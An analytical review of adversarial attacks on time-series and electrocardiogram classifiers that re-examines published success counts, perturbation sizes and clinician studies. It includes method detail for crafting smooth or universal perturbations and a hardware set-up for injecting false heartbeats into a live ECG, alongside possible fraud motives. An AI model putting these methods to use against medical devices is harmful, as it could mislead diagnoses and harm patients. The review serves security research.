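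### Imitating a classifier that has no gradient

The student, which imitates the target classifier, is a small convolutional network called LeNet-5. The attacker runs a set of series through the target once, records the outputs, and trains the student to reproduce them. The attacker then trains the generator against the student, hoping that the generator's perturbations will also fool the target.

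In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the label for each series and has no access to the classifier's training data. In what the preprint calls the white-box version, the student learns from a probability for every class. FCN already produces these probabilities, but 1-NN DTW produces only distances, so Karim and colleagues converted them. For each class, they took the distance to the nearest training series of that class, reversed its sign, and applied the softmax function, which exponentiates the numbers and scales them to sum to 1. If the nearest normal heartbeat is at distance 2 and the nearest infarction is at distance 4, the result is 0.88 for normal and 0.12 for infarction. The nearest neighbour's class always gets the highest probability, so the classifier's decisions stay the same, but the student can now learn how close each decision was.

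A neural network's probabilities are often so lopsided that they give the student little information beyond the label. Raw scores of 10 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.00005. The white-box version therefore divides the raw scores by 10 before applying softmax, a standard step in this kind of imitation. The probabilities in the example then become 0.73 and 0.27.

The attack on 1-NN DTW is "white-box" in a loose sense, because the attacker sees scores but no gradient and still has to train the generator against the student model. Only the white-box attack on FCN trains the generator directly against the target.

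### The data and the scoring

The 42 datasets come from four categories of the UCR archive: sensor readings, electrocardiograms, eye movements and blood-flow measurements. Karim and colleagues chose these categories because attacks on such data could be a security concern. This selection suits a security study better than the whole archive, which includes data with no obvious security relevance, such as leaf outlines. The sensor category still contains some data of this kind, such as the changing brightness of stars.

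Testing on only part of the archive can make a method look better than it is. Dau and colleagues showed this with a deliberately silly classifier that discards the first quarter of every series. It beat the ordinary Euclidean version on each of 20 hand-picked datasets, but on only 19 of the full 85. Selecting datasets by category leaves less room to pick the ones that favor a method.

The target classifiers were trained on the archive's training sets, which the attacker never used. The researchers split each test set into two halves with the same mix of classes. They trained the student and the generator on one half and held out the other. They tried five values of β, from 0.1 to 0.00001.

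A perturbed series counts as a success only if the classifier labelled the original correctly and labels the perturbed version differently. This rule excludes errors the classifier was already making. Any wrong label counts, although the generator aims for a particular one.

The documentation for the code of *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* confirms that the detailed counts come from the half of the series used to train the generator. Success on these series is a weaker result than success on new ones. For the unseen half, the preprint has only a chart, in which the white-box attack on FCN again came first, followed by the two attacks on 1-NN DTW, with the black-box attack on FCN last. The code saves only the generator trained with the last β in the list, so testing another value on unseen series requires training the generator again.

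### How many attacks succeeded

The totals below are sums over the appendix tables of *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*. The mean squared error column shows the average squared change per time step, averaged over the 42 datasets.

| Classifier and what the attacker sees | Successes, 42 datasets | Mean squared error | ECG200 | Trace, target class 1 | Trace, target class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
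| FCN, gradients | 12,550 | 0.122 | 25 | 1 | 37 |
| FCN, labels only | 4,274 | 0.117 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1-NN DTW, class scores | 6,449 | 0.145 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 1-NN DTW, labels only | 6,589 | 0.137 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The preprint contradicts itself about the second row. It first states that black-box attacks on FCN had more successes than either attack on 1-NN DTW, then a few sentences later that black-box attacks had the fewest successes on FCN. The tables support the later statement. With labels only, attacks on FCN had fewer successes than attacks on 1-NN DTW for 32 of the 42 datasets, more for seven and the same number for three. The preprint's Wilcoxon test also finds a clear difference (p < 0.001), but the p-value doesn't show the direction of the difference.

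This undermines the preprint's conclusion that FCN is more prone to attack than 1-NN DTW. FCN did worse only when the attacker had its gradients, and 1-NN DTW has no gradients. When the attacker saw only labels from both classifiers, FCN was harder to attack. The comparison therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a neural network becomes much easier to attack once the attacker has its parameters.

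The black-box attack was more realistic than the white-box one but had about a third as many successes on FCN. BIM's perturbations had kept about three quarters of their effect when transferred between ResNet and FCN, two similar networks trained on the same data. Here the student had a different design and learned only from labels, on different series. On ECG200, it trained on 50 heartbeats.

Overall, the attack on 1-NN DTW did no better with class scores than with labels, as the total numbers of successes were within about 2% of each other. On NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax2, a dataset of fetal heart recordings, however, the attack succeeded 759 times with scores and 69 times with labels. It also made far larger changes with scores, with a mean squared error of 0.097 compared with 0.002. The two rows probably come from different values of β, which the tables don't report. Success counts mean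 little without the size of the changes, which differs from row to row.

The totals also depend heavily on a few large datasets. Wafer alone accounts for 2,805 of the 12,550 successes in the first row. The tables give neither the classifiers' accuracies nor the number of series attacked, so readers can't calculate success rates from the tables alone. The white-box attack on FCN changed a correct label for half of the 50 heartbeats from ECG200, and the black-box attack did so for 8%.

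### Were all 42 datasets susceptible?

The abstract states that both classifiers were susceptible to attacks on all 42 datasets, but the tables show an exception for Trace, a set of simulated instrument readings from a nuclear power plant. With the standard target class, neither attack on 1-NN DTW ever succeeded, and the white-box attack on FCN succeeded once. Karim and colleagues then changed the target class, and the four counts rose to the values in the last column. Half of Trace's test set is 50 series, so 37 successes is a success rate of about three quarters. They explain that it is easier to move a series into a class that resembles its own.

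The claim is therefore true by a weak standard, under which one success for some choice of target class is enough to make a dataset susceptible. In the black-box attack on FCN, 15 of the 42 datasets had five successes or fewer, and four had exactly one. Some series lie so close to the border between two classes that almost any disturbance would change their label, and the study did not test random changes of the same size for comparison. For the datasets with few successes, the counts can't distinguish an effective attack from ordinary sensitivity to noise.

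The Trace results also show that a low count of successful attacks doesn't prove robustness. The generator attacked one class, with five settings, and choosing a different class raised the number of successes on Trace from one to 37. An attacker who can try every target class would probably succeed more often than the tables show on many other datasets too.

A later abstract, on the project page *Time Series Classification*, repeats the claim about all 42 datasets. It also reports that the generator's black-box attacks succeeded more often than FGSM's, and that a simple defence made the generator less successful. The comparison with FGSM is informative only if both attacks changed the series by similar amounts.

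### How large the changes were

The preprint describes the changes in the black-box attack on FCN as indiscernible. The mean squared error for that attack averages 0.117, and the square root converts it to the scale of the data:

√0.12 ≈ 0.35

The generator's average mean squared error of 0.12 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.35, or about a third of a standard deviation on a z-normalised series. The change need not be 0.35 at every step, because a few large spikes can produce the same average as many moderate shifts. The usual budget of 0.1 caps the mean squared error at 0.1² = 0.01, so a perturbation with an error of 0.12, about twelve times that cap, cannot fit within it.

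The conversion assumes z-normalised data. That is safe for 24 of the 42 datasets, which come from the older, normalised part of the archive. Their average for this attack is slightly higher, at 0.127. The other 18 were added later, and many are in raw units, so the same error may mean something quite different for them unless the researchers normalised the series themselves.

Changes of a third of a standard deviation are easily visible on the flat part of a heartbeat. Across the four attacks and 42 datasets, only three of the 168 average errors are below 0.01. Two of those three are impressive results for the white-box attack on FCN, where the generator did find small perturbations. It succeeded 899 times on StarLightCurves with an error of 0.002, which is a typical change of about 0.04, and 913 times on NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax2 with an error of 0.008. On the other datasets, its success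 counts are better compared with those of attacks given three or four times the budget BIM had in the archive-wide test, rather than with BIM's own results.

### Several channels at once

Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, applied the same method to 18 datasets with 2 to 28 channels. For 1-NN DTW, they computed a distance for each channel and added the distances. The generator could change every channel, so the study doesn't cover an attacker who controls only some of the sensors.

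The pattern from univariate data was stronger here. Summed over the 18 datasets, the white-box attack on FCN succeeded 3,018 times and the black-box attack 245 times. On CharacterTrajectories, which records pen movements, successes fell from 706 to 9. The attacks on 1-NN DTW succeeded 858 times with class scores and 1,015 times with labels only. Harford and colleagues repeat the claim that black-box attacks succeed more often on FCN than on 1-NN DTW, but their tables show about four times as many black-box successes on 1-NN DTW.

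Some successful attacks required large changes. On Cricket, the black-box attack on FCN succeeded once, with a mean squared error of 3.05, or a typical change of about 1.7 per value. If the data were z-normalised, that change would be larger than most values in the signal.

Some white-box counts for FCN are also inconsistent with the paper's description. The paper describes the same division of each test set into halves, but three counts are larger than half the test set. ArticularyWordRecognition has 223 successes from 300 test series, JapaneseVowels has 224 from 370, and UWaveGestureLibrary has 166 from 320. For AtrialFibrillation, which has 15 test series, the paper reports 13 successes after a change of target class. Either these counts cover more series than the paper describes or they contain errors, so success rates calculated from them would be unreliable. The inconsistency does not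 explain the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, because half of the 3,018 white-box successes is still about six times the 245 black-box successes.

Harford and colleagues point out that the generator and the student are small enough to run on a portable device. This makes the method attractive in practice, because the attacker trains both networks once, elsewhere, and the device then only has to compute the student's gradient and run the generator once for each new series. It still can't start until it has the whole series.

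### One perturbation for every series

A universal perturbation avoids that wait because it is a single fixed sequence δ that the attacker adds to whatever series arrives, intended to change the label of most of them. The attacker needs access to a classifier and some sample data to compute δ, but can then apply it with one addition per time step, without a gradient, a generator or the values still to come. Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2020), in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, studied such perturbations alongside attacks computed separately for each series. Researchers later applied the idea to electrocardiograms.

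The attacker can compute δ by going through the sample series one at a time. Whenever the current δ fails to fool the classifier on a series, the attacker finds a small addition that makes it succeed, adds it to δ, and clips the result to the budget. After several rounds, δ contains the changes that work on many series at once.

A fixed perturbation has a handicap that a linear classifier makes plain. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x + b and labels a heartbeat normal if the score is positive. Adding δ changes the score to

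w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

The last term is the same for every heartbeat. If it is positive, it can change a classification from infarction to normal but never the reverse. The full ECG200 data contain 67 infarctions and 133 normal heartbeats, so a perfect linear classifier would make at most 67 errors under a perturbation that pushes towards "normal", however large. FGSM can push the two classes in opposite directions. A universal perturbation can fool a two-class network in both directions only because the network is not linear. An attacker who just wants every patient to look healthy only needs to push in one direction.

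Timing is another difficulty. A perturbation computed for heartbeats that begin at step 1 may be useless if the attacker adds it three steps late. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) presents a perturbation designed to work whenever it starts, and tests it on speech and on radio emissions from electronic devices.

That paper measures an attack's size by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the signal's mean square divided by the perturbation's mean square. A higher ratio means a smaller attack. A z-normalised series has a mean square of 1, so moving every value by 0.1 gives 20 decibels. The mean squared error of 0.12 from Karim and colleagues' generator gives about 9 decibels.

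### GENADA and the price of a fast attack

Baronov and colleagues returned to the trained generator in August 2026 with GENADA, and speed was their main argument for it. Their generator G doesn't need a gradient as an extra input. It reads the series and produces the perturbation directly:

δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the perturbation always stays within the budget ε. During training, the researchers hold the classifier fixed and adjust the generator until the classifier gives the opposite label. Without modification, this works only for two-class problems. After training, they replace tanh with the sign function, which moves every value by the full ε. With their budgets of 0.3 to 0.4, the mean squared error is between 0.09 and 0.16, so GENADA's changes are in the same range as those of the 2019 generator.

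An iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator up to 20 times in smaller steps. The researchers compared both versions with FGSM and a ten-step iterative FGSM, the same procedure as BIM. They used three datasets, PowerCons (household electricity use, 180 test series), GunPoint (150 test series) and Strawberry (spectra of fruit purées, 370 test series). They attacked an LSTM, ResCNN (a convolutional network with shortcut connections) and PatchTST (a transformer that reads a series in short segments). The table shows the fooling rate, the share of predictions that the attack changed.

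| Dataset and target | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
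| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

Iterative FGSM has the highest rate in six of the nine rows. Its average is 80%, against 71% for GENADA and 74% for iGENADA. The comparison gives the generators an advantage, because their figures are the best results from several designs, while the gradient attacks had no such range of designs.

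The largest win for a generator, on PowerCons with the LSTM, is probably due more to a weak baseline than to a strong generator. Iterative FGSM reached only 11.3% there, less than a third of the single-step attack's rate. An iterative attack with the same budget should normally do at least as well as a single step, and iGENADA's 67.4% shows that damaging perturbations existed. This suggests gradient masking, where a classifier looks robust because its gradients are uninformative, or a poorly chosen step size.

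Baronov and colleagues report that both versions of GENADA produced perturbations faster than the gradient attacks, but they give the times only as points on a chart. The advantage is plausible, since ten-step iterative FGSM needs ten forward and backward passes through the classifier for each series, while GENADA needs one forward pass through the generator. However, training the generator also takes passes through the classifier. GENADA's attacks typically stopped improving after 10 to 100 rounds of training. With GunPoint's 50 training series, that takes 500 to 5,000 forward and backward passes, as many as iterative FGSM would need to attack 50 to 500 series, and the test set has 150. A generator therefore saves computation for an attacker with many series to alter, but it may not save any on a dataset of this size.

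Those training passes also require the classifier's gradients. The researchers report that generators stayed effective when their architecture differed from the classifier's, but such a generator could still have been trained on that classifier's gradients. The table doesn't give separate fooling rates for classifiers that the generator wasn't trained against.

In a variant they call distillation, the attacker runs iterative FGSM once on the training series, stores the perturbations, and trains the generator to reproduce them without going back to the classifier. This reduces the access the attacker needs, but the first step still uses the classifier's gradients. On Strawberry, the largest dataset, the best of these generators nearly matched the attack they had learned from, and one design beat it on two of the three targets. On GunPoint, which gave the generators only 50 examples to learn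 from, the weaker designs did much worse than the attack. Baronov and colleagues suggest collecting the perturbations with a black-box attack instead, which would remove the need for the classifier's parameters but require however many queries that attack needs.

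## Electrocardiogram classifiers and smooth perturbations

Recordings from a smartwatch or chest patch are long and messy, unlike the pre-cut heartbeats in the UCR archive. They often contain half a minute of voltage from one pair of electrodes, and a neural network then labels the rhythm. In 2019, two research groups attacked such networks, and both showed the altered traces to doctors, which the archive-wide test had not done.

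*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Xintian Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) and *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) both used recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a public competition to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The first paper is a preprint, and a later version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. *ECGadv* first circulated in January 2019. The Challenge collection has 8,528 recordings, lasting from 9 seconds to about a minute. Normal rhythm appears in 5,076 of them, atrial fibrillation in 758 and some other rhythm in 2,415, and the remaining 279 are classed as noise.

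### Why a sign-based attack leaves steps in the trace

FGSM and BIM ignore the order of the values, so they don't force neighbouring values to change together. Han and colleagues first tried BIM, under the name PGD, with 20 steps of size 1 and a limit of 10 units on the change to each value. Values whose derivative keeps its sign end up at the limit, so the perturbation tends to consist of flat stretches at +10 and −10, with jumps of up to 20 between consecutive samples.

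These units appear to be microvolts, based on a later description of the same limit. The main spike of a heartbeat is often about 1,000 microvolts high, so the jumps are small. But samples in this collection are only 1/300 of a second apart, and between beats the voltage hardly changes from one sample to the next. A heart doesn't produce square corners between beats, and Han and colleagues expected a physician to recognise such a trace as unreal.

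Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to how people look at the data. They changed a few numbers in a row by 0.1 and displayed the original and altered rows both as grey squares and as curves. The difference is much easier to see in the curves. People read an ECG by its shape, but an L∞ budget borrowed from image research does not measure shape. It treats a smooth swell of 10 microvolts and a jagged one as the same size.

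### Han and colleagues: smoothing inside the attack

Han and colleagues kept the budget but inserted an averaging step between the numbers the attacker chooses and the perturbation that reaches the trace:

x′ = x + (1/m) · Σᵢ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

Here x is the original trace, x′ is the altered one, and θ is a sequence of the same length whose values the attacker can choose within ±10. The symbol ⊛ stands for convolution, and K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel with s weights that sum to 1 and fall off from the centre at a rate set by σ. Each value of the perturbation is thus a weighted average of nearby values of θ. The researchers averaged the results of five kernels (m = 5), with widths from 5 to 19 samples.

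A simpler kernel with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ shows the effect. Suppose the attacker has chosen θ = 10, −10, 10, 10, 10, −10, 10. The second smoothed value is ¼ · 10 + ½ · (−10) + ¼ · 10 = 0, and the third is ¼ · (−10) + ½ · 10 + ¼ · 10 = 5. For the five middle values:

| | Values | Jumps between neighbours | Variance of the jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before smoothing | −10, 10, 10, 10, −10 | 20, 0, 0, −20 | 200 |
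| After smoothing | 0, 5, 10, 5, 0 | 5, 5, −5, −5 | 25 |

The largest jump falls from 20 to 5. With the five kernels that Han and colleagues used, no jump can exceed about 3.3. An average of numbers between −10 and 10 stays in that range, so the perturbation remains within the budget.

Smoothing has a price, which the example also shows. The attack had pushed two of the five values down by 10, and after smoothing those two don't move at all. An attacker who computes a jagged perturbation first and smooths it afterwards can lose much of its effect this way. Han and colleagues avoided this by following the gradient with respect to θ, so that the attack takes the smoothing into account:

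θ ← clip( θ + α · sign(∇_θ J(x′, y)) )

Here y is the correct label, J is the loss as before, and the clip keeps θ within ±10. Because the kernels are symmetric, the gradient with respect to θ is the ordinary gradient smoothed by the same kernels. Each step therefore raises a value of θ if raising the corresponding sample and its neighbours together would increase the loss, even if raising that sample alone would not. The researchers started from the jagged perturbation and ran 40 of these steps.

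Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network from the competition, trained on 90% of the recordings. On the remaining 10%, the network averaged 88% accuracy across the three rhythm classes. The attack changed the label of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly, which left about 23% of all test recordings correctly classified. For atrial fibrillation recordings, the attack aimed for the label "normal", a mistake that could leave a patient untreated. For the other classes, any wrong label counted as a success. Medical Xpress (2020) wrongly reported the 74% as normal recordings mistaken for atrial fibrillation.

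Han and colleagues also tested whether such traces are rare. They added random noise to an altered trace and smoothed the result 1,000 times, and the network misclassified all 1,000 versions. Across the test recordings on which the attack had worked, noise of this kind still gave misclassified traces for 87.6%. They then joined the left half of one altered trace to the right half of another where the two crossed, and the network misclassified these hybrids too. The misclassified traces therefore fill a fairly wide band around the original. Every one of these experiments began with a perturbation that already worked, so they don't show that ordinary noise would cause a misclassification. Adding the same noise to untouched recordings would have tested that, but the preprint reports no such control.

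### Chen and colleagues: a penalty on jaggedness

Chen and colleagues set no limit on each value. They adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack, which turns the search for a small change that produces a chosen label t into a single quantity to minimise:

D(x, x′) + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max( 0, maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′) )

D measures how different the two traces are. Z is the network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, and c sets how much weight f gets relative to D. If the scores are 5 for atrial fibrillation, 2 for normal and 1 for other rhythms, and the target is "normal", then f is 5 − 2 = 3. Minimisation raises the score for "normal" relative to the highest of the others until the two are equal. After that, f is zero and only D is left to reduce. The search therefore tends to end just across the border between the two labels, with no more distortion than is necessary to cross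 it.

The usual choice for D is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation δ = x′ − x. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a measure of smoothness:

d(δ) = var( δ₂ − δ₁, δ₃ − δ₂, …, δₙ − δₙ₋₁ )

The last column of the table above shows this value, which smoothing lowers from 200 to 25. The researchers first considered dynamic time warping, which studies of human judgement favour for comparing curves. But its differentiable version took about 12 seconds per step, compared with 0.05 seconds for the smoothness measure, and altering one trace takes hundreds of steps.

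Some large perturbations score zero on the smoothness measure. A steady slope does, because the differences between consecutive samples are all equal and so have no variance, although Chen and colleagues write that a zero score means the attacker has added a constant. Even a gentle slope adds up to a large change over the 9,000 samples of a 30-second trace. They kept the altered trace at mean 0 and variance 1 so that a normalisation step couldn't remove the perturbation, and this also limits how far the trace can drift. They also tested combining smoothness with a small L2 penalty.

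Chen and colleagues attacked a 34-layer ResNet that other researchers had built to reproduce a well-known arrhythmia classifier and published with its parameters. They took 1,300 recordings that the network classified correctly and tried to make it assign each one to each of the three other classes, which required 3,900 attacks for each version of D. Based on their percentages, the L2 version failed 31 times, the smooth version failed once, and the combination never failed.

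Han and colleagues' 74% is lower, but their attack could change the signal by at most 10 microvolts, while the *ECGadv* attack had no limit. *ECGadv* reports success rates and human judgements but not the size of the changes.

### What the doctors were asked

Han and colleagues recruited two clinicians, one specializing in general medicine and the other in the heart's electrical activity. In one task, the clinicians looked at 250 pairs of traces, each an original and its smoothly altered version, and said whether both belonged to the same class. On average, they said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%. This is good evidence that the alterations did not change the medical content, although showing the two traces together encourages the answer "same".

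The other task was to pick out the altered trace in each pair. The clinicians were right for 95% of 100 pairs with the jagged attack and 62% of 100 pairs with the smooth attack, where guessing would give 50%. On the smooth attack, the heart specialist scored 65% and the other clinician 59%. Guessing would produce a score of 65% or more less than once in 500 attempts, so the specialist could very probably see some difference. The abstract of *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* nevertheless calls the altered traces invisible to expert evaluation. Lior Jankelson, the senior author, told Healio in *Safety, reliability crucial in AI development for ECG readings* (2020) that a human reviewer "would not see any difference". That is a little stronger than the data support. However, a doctor in a clinic has no original to compare with, which makes the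 task harder than it was in the study.

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test with lay people and a smaller one with cardiologists. In the larger test, 57 workers recruited online saw an original trace with two altered versions and chose the one closer to the original. Five workers judged each of 600 examples in each of three pairings, for a total of 9,000 judgements. The majority preferred the smooth version to the L2 version in 81% of cases and to the combination in 60%. The workers only chose between altered versions, so these figures don't show whether anyone would have noticed that the better one was altered if they had seen it on its own.

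The three cardiologists each classified 48 traces in shuffled order, without knowing which were altered. The traces were 12 originals (six normal, three with atrial fibrillation and three with other rhythms) and three altered versions of each, one per measure. All three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same label as its original. The only disagreement with the database was that one cardiologist read an original with atrial fibrillation as another rhythm.

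Twelve altered traces per measure is very few, since an attack that changed a cardiologist's reading one time in ten would still have had about a 28% chance of changing none of them. More awkwardly, the jagged L2 versions did as well as the smooth ones. Chen and colleagues explain that cardiologists read the rhythm from the intervals between peaks, while most of the perturbation was in the valleys. They add that the cardiologists noticed the small irregularities but thought they might be instrument noise.

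The two studies are consistent because noticing an alteration is different from misreading the trace. Han and colleagues' clinicians spotted the jagged traces almost every time when asked to look for tampering, while Chen and colleagues' cardiologists read equally jagged-looking ones correctly when asked for a diagnosis. Smoothness helps an attacker get past someone who suspects fraud, but it makes little difference with a busy cardiologist who is used to noise from loose electrodes. In either case, a human who reads the trace gets the rhythm right. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) agrees about how the two kinds of trace look, but relies on its authors' own inspection of a plotted sample.

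### From a stored file to a live signal

All the attacks so far edit an existing recording. Chen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who adds an interfering signal while the device is measuring. This attacker doesn't know when the recording starts, so the perturbation has to work at any time offset. It also has to remain effective after the ECG device filters its input, typically removing slow drift below 0.05 Hz and mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz.

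To make the perturbation work regardless of timing, the researchers shifted it by random amounts at each step of the search and minimised the average loss over the shifts, a technique called expectation over transformation. To make it withstand filtering, they removed the filtered frequencies from it during the search. They computed each perturbation from one recording and then added it, at 200 random offsets, to 100 randomly chosen recordings of the same class. Success rates ranged from 97% to 100%, depending on the pair of classes.

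These perturbations were allowed to be large. The method sets a minimum size as well as a maximum, because a weak perturbation doesn't carry over to other people. The human tests didn't cover these perturbations. They lasted the full 30 seconds, and when Chen and colleagues shortened them to as little as 5 seconds, the success rate fell steeply for most pairs of classes. It fell least when the target was "other rhythm", a broad class that is easy to reach. Chen and colleagues didn't run a physical test because they lacked the equipment.

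Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, built a hardware attack. They attached an electrode to the chest of a healthy volunteer and passed the signal through an AD8232, a common amplifier and filter module. A laptop with a National Instruments myDAQ, a device that records and generates voltages, monitored the heartbeat for five seconds, measured its rhythm and height, and then produced a matching series of false signals. An ordinary audio mixer added these to the real ECG, and an Arduino board digitised the sum for the classifier. The attacker's equipment was wired between the electrode and the device.

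The classifier labelled single beats instead of whole recordings, so the researchers designed a perturbation shorter than one beat, which they call an adversarial beat. They chose its shape a to maximise

E[ log P(target | b + shift(a)) ] − λ · Σ |A(f)|

The first term is the average log-probability of the target class over all kinds of heartbeat b and all positions within the beat. The second sums the perturbation's strength A(f) over the frequencies f that the device filters out, those outside 0.5 to 50 Hz, so that the perturbation isn't concentrated where it would be removed. A tall perturbation can look like an extra heartbeat and disrupt the program that cuts the ECG into beats, so Ono and colleagues searched for the lowest height that still gave an acceptable success rate.

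One adversarial beat imitated a premature beat from the upper chambers of the heart, and the other imitated one from the lower chambers. In software, the first succeeded 65.4% of the time and the second 56.2%. Both were clearly visible, with heights of 0.19 and 0.4 on a scale where a heartbeat runs from 0 to 1.

The researchers used the hardware to run ten two-minute trials for each adversarial beat, with 40 injections per trial, and ten trials without an attack.

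| | Success in software | Injections per trial | Extra beats of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-chamber beat | 65.4% | 40 | about 5 |
| Ventricular beat | 56.2% | 40 | about 3 |

At the software success rates, the counts would have been about 26 and 22, so the hardware success rates were roughly a fifth and a seventh of those in simulation. Ono and colleagues attribute the gap to electrical noise, errors in stretching the perturbation to the length of each beat, and cases where the perturbation landed on a peak.

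The small counts also need careful interpretation because the classifier made mistakes even without an attack, labelling an average of 11.6 of the volunteer's roughly 150 normal beats as premature beats from the upper chambers. The attack raised this average to 16.4, but the averages were published without a measure of spread. The ventricular attack had more effect than its count of 3 suggests, because about 45 beats per trial ended up in classes that were neither normal nor the target. It was fairly effective at causing errors but rarely produced the intended diagnosis.

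That difference matters for the fraud the researchers describe, in which a physician feigns three or four premature beats in a row to justify medication. If each injection has about a 12% chance of success, independent of the others, three in a row would succeed about twice in a thousand tries. Ono and colleagues also concede that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious. Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!* announced a longer journal version, which was published in January 2026 and is still described as a feasibility study.

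### SCAR and the limits of "small"

A live attack like Ono and colleagues' needs a universal perturbation. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) study universal perturbations for hospital ECGs, which record several leads (views of the heart from different electrodes) at once. They report that universal perturbations aren't effective within the 10-microvolt limit of earlier ECG attacks, and they attribute this to differences between patients. An attack on one recording can use any weakness of the network around that recording, but a universal perturbation can only use what all the recordings have in common, and hearts differ in rate, in the height of the spike and in the shape of the waves that follow. However, they give no success rate at 10 microvolts. When they varied the limit, they started at 20 microvolts on five of the chest leads and left the other leads at 100.

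SCAR allows changes of 100 microvolts on the limb leads and the first chest lead, and 200 on the other chest leads, which is 10 to 20 times the earlier limit. Like Han and colleagues, Jia and Liao build the smoothing into the search. They remove frequencies above 15 Hz from the gradient, average it over windows of about 50 milliseconds, take a step, clip the perturbation to the limits, and continue with the next recordings. The comparison method used the same limits and filters but applied the filters only after computing the perturbation. The table gives the fooling rates.

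| Data and target | Filtering afterwards | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, the convolutional network used to compute the attack | 80.27% | 82.46% |
| PTB-XL, ResNet | 16.60% | 58.09% |
| PTB-XL, convolutional transformer | 34.78% | 30.95% |
| CPSC2018, convolutional network | 25.26% | 29.20% |
| Chapman-Shaoxing, convolutional network | 31.12% | 35.38% |

Smoothing during the search hardly helped on the source network. The evidence for the method comes from the ResNet, where smoothing more than tripled the attack's success rate. The method did slightly worse on the transformer, and on the two other collections of recordings it fooled the network only about a third of the time. Transfer to one other network trained on the same hospital data does not show that a perturbation would work on any ECG system.

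Of the successful attacks, 90.2% ended in the same label, myocardial infarction. This is unsurprising, since a universal perturbation changes every input in the same way. Jia and Liao offer a more specific explanation, that the perturbation raises the ST segment, the stretch of the trace just after the main spike, and so makes the recording look like a heart attack. Their example shows this effect. But they don't describe aligning the recordings by heartbeat, and without alignment, a bump at a fixed time falls after the spike in one patient and before it in another. The explanation may therefore hold for only some recordings.

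If it does hold, the perturbation is not small by diagnostic standards. Cardiologists generally take an ST elevation of 100 microvolts in neighbouring leads as a sign of infarction, with somewhat higher thresholds in two of the chest leads. SCAR's limits therefore allow changes about as large as that elevation. Jia and Liao defend 200 microvolts with a similarity index that stays above 0.93, where 1 means identical, though they call the result visible rewriting. The index doesn't account for which part of the trace a diagnosis depends on.

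If an altered trace would show an infarction to any trained reader, the network is right to report one, so the forged trace hardly shows a weakness in the network. Altered traces that a cardiologist would still call normal are real adversarial examples, although the changes are easy to see. The two groups can't be told apart from the paper, which reports only that cardiologists found the changes plausible. It doesn't say how many cardiologists took part, how many traces they judged or what they were asked. Jia and Liao add that a stricter cut-off of 5 Hz makes the altered trace visually indistinguishable from the original, but they give no success rate for that version.

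### Who would gain, and what they would need

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) that people in health care may have motives to attack these systems. Insurers increasingly use machine learning to check claims, and American providers already shape their records to get paid, for instance by entering codes for more expensive services than they performed. A company testing a drug might add a perturbation to the readings taken after treatment. The ECG studies add other possible attackers. *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) points to the wearers, who may want to hide or fake a heart condition.

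| Possible attacker | Possible gain | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer of the device | Mislead an employer, a court or an insurer | The device, but not the network's parameters |
| Doctor or hospital staff | Bill for unnecessary treatment | Device and recordings, perhaps details of the network |
| Device manufacturer | A share in a hospital's fraud | The hardware, before delivery |
| Company running a drug trial | A better result for its product | The trial's own data |
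| Intruder | Profit or amusement | Recordings on their way to a cloud service |

The first weakness of these attack scenarios is the access they require. Han and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Ono and colleagues all used the network's gradients, which few potential attackers would have. Medical Xpress reports that Han and colleagues thought their attack would be hard to repeat on a real device because it requires direct access to the data. Ono and colleagues narrowed their list of possible attackers to hospital staff with inside knowledge of the classifier. Some attacks need less knowledge. The 2022 defence paper describes one from 2020 that works without the network's parameters and smooths its perturbation with a low-pass filter. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* applies black-box attacks to a heart-rhythm network. These attackers would still have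 to get the altered trace into the system.

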